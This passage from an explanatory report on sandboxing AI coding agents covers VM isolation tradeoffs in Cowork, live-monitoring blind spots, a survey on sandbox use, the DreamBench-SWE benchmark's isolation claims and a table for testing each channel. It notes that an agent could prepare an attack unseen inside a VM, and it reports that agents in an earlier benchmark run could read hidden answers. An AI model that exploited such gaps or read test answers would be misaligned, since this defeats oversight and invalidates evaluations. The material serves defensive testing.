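Seven of the 89 tasks required something the strictest rules forbade, so even a perfect agent would have lost 7.9 percentage points. Improving the sandbox's software would not recover those tasks, and an operator who needs them has to open a channel.

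Stronger isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop onto the host because of VM start-up failures. Local tool servers had also been harder to audit inside the VM, and VM updates could break the software they depended on. Hardware can also limit isolation. *Steerability via constraints* uses a VM for full isolation but falls back to containers when the user and the agent both need the graphics processor.

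A VM also hides the agent from a company's security software, which detects Cowork's VM only as a single hypervisor process. Anthropic acknowledges that the logs administrators can collect afterwards do not replace live monitoring, and it advises other developers to raise the issue with customers early.

A company could see some of what an agent does by watching the traffic that crosses the VM's boundary, without opening the VM. Cowork's tool calls pass through proxies that enforce file and network rules and can inspect what a tool returns before Claude receives it. The company would still miss whatever the agent does entirely inside the VM, such as preparing an attack that it hasn't yet launched.

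These designs protect only people who use them. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The figure is rough because he recruited respondents through his own contacts, a startup community and a university course. They complained about difficult installation and awkward file sharing, among other things. An inconvenient sandbox may therefore protect fewer people than a weaker one that is on by default.

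### A claim about one channel

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) is a good example of how to describe partial isolation. The benchmark tests whether coding agents remember useful facts from earlier sessions, so the results would be invalid if an agent could read the hidden answers. Singh claims that the agents' containers hold no hidden tests or reference solutions. He also says the runs are not isolated from the network, because the agents must contact a hosted AI model. The prompt told them not to make other network calls, but he doesn't count this as isolation.

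An audit of an earlier run found that agents could read files outside their task folder, including the answers, so Singh stopped using those results as positive evidence. If the new version can't start a container, it records a failure instead of running the agent without one. Singh also planted a marker file outside the container and confirmed that the agent couldn't read it. He warns that mounting a folder later for debugging could undo this isolation.

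Readers can work out the remaining risks from a claim this specific. Singh discloses that the containers also hold login data for the model service, and because the network is open, the file isolation can't stop that data from reaching outsiders. Few readers would have thought to ask about this risk if he had written only that the agents were sandboxed.

### Testing each channel

Davidovich and colleagues check every restriction before each run and stop if one is inactive. Testers can check an ordinary sandbox the same way, using harmless marker files, test accounts and their own servers. Each check needs an operation that should fail and a similar one that should work, because a broken sandbox can refuse everything and appear secure.

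| Channel | Should fail | Should work |
|---|---|---|
| File changes | Altering a marker file outside the workspace | Saving a file in the workspace |
| File reads | Reading a marker file in an unshared folder | Reading a project file |
| Network | Reaching an unlisted test server | Reaching a listed one |
| Permitted services | Using a second test account | Using the session's own account |
| Programs on the host | Contacting a test service with no permission | Contacting a service the task needs |
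| Credentials | Finding a dummy key stored on the host | Logging in by the approved route |
| Helper programs | A harmless marker in a build file taking effect on the host | The same build running in the sandbox |
| Other sessions | Reading a marker left by another session | Reading the session's own files |
| Start-up | Running a command when the sandbox is unavailable | Running it when the sandbox is ready |

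Testers should repeat the checks after every software update, new tool server or change to the shared folders, and record a separate result for each channel. They should also record which channels nobody has tested.
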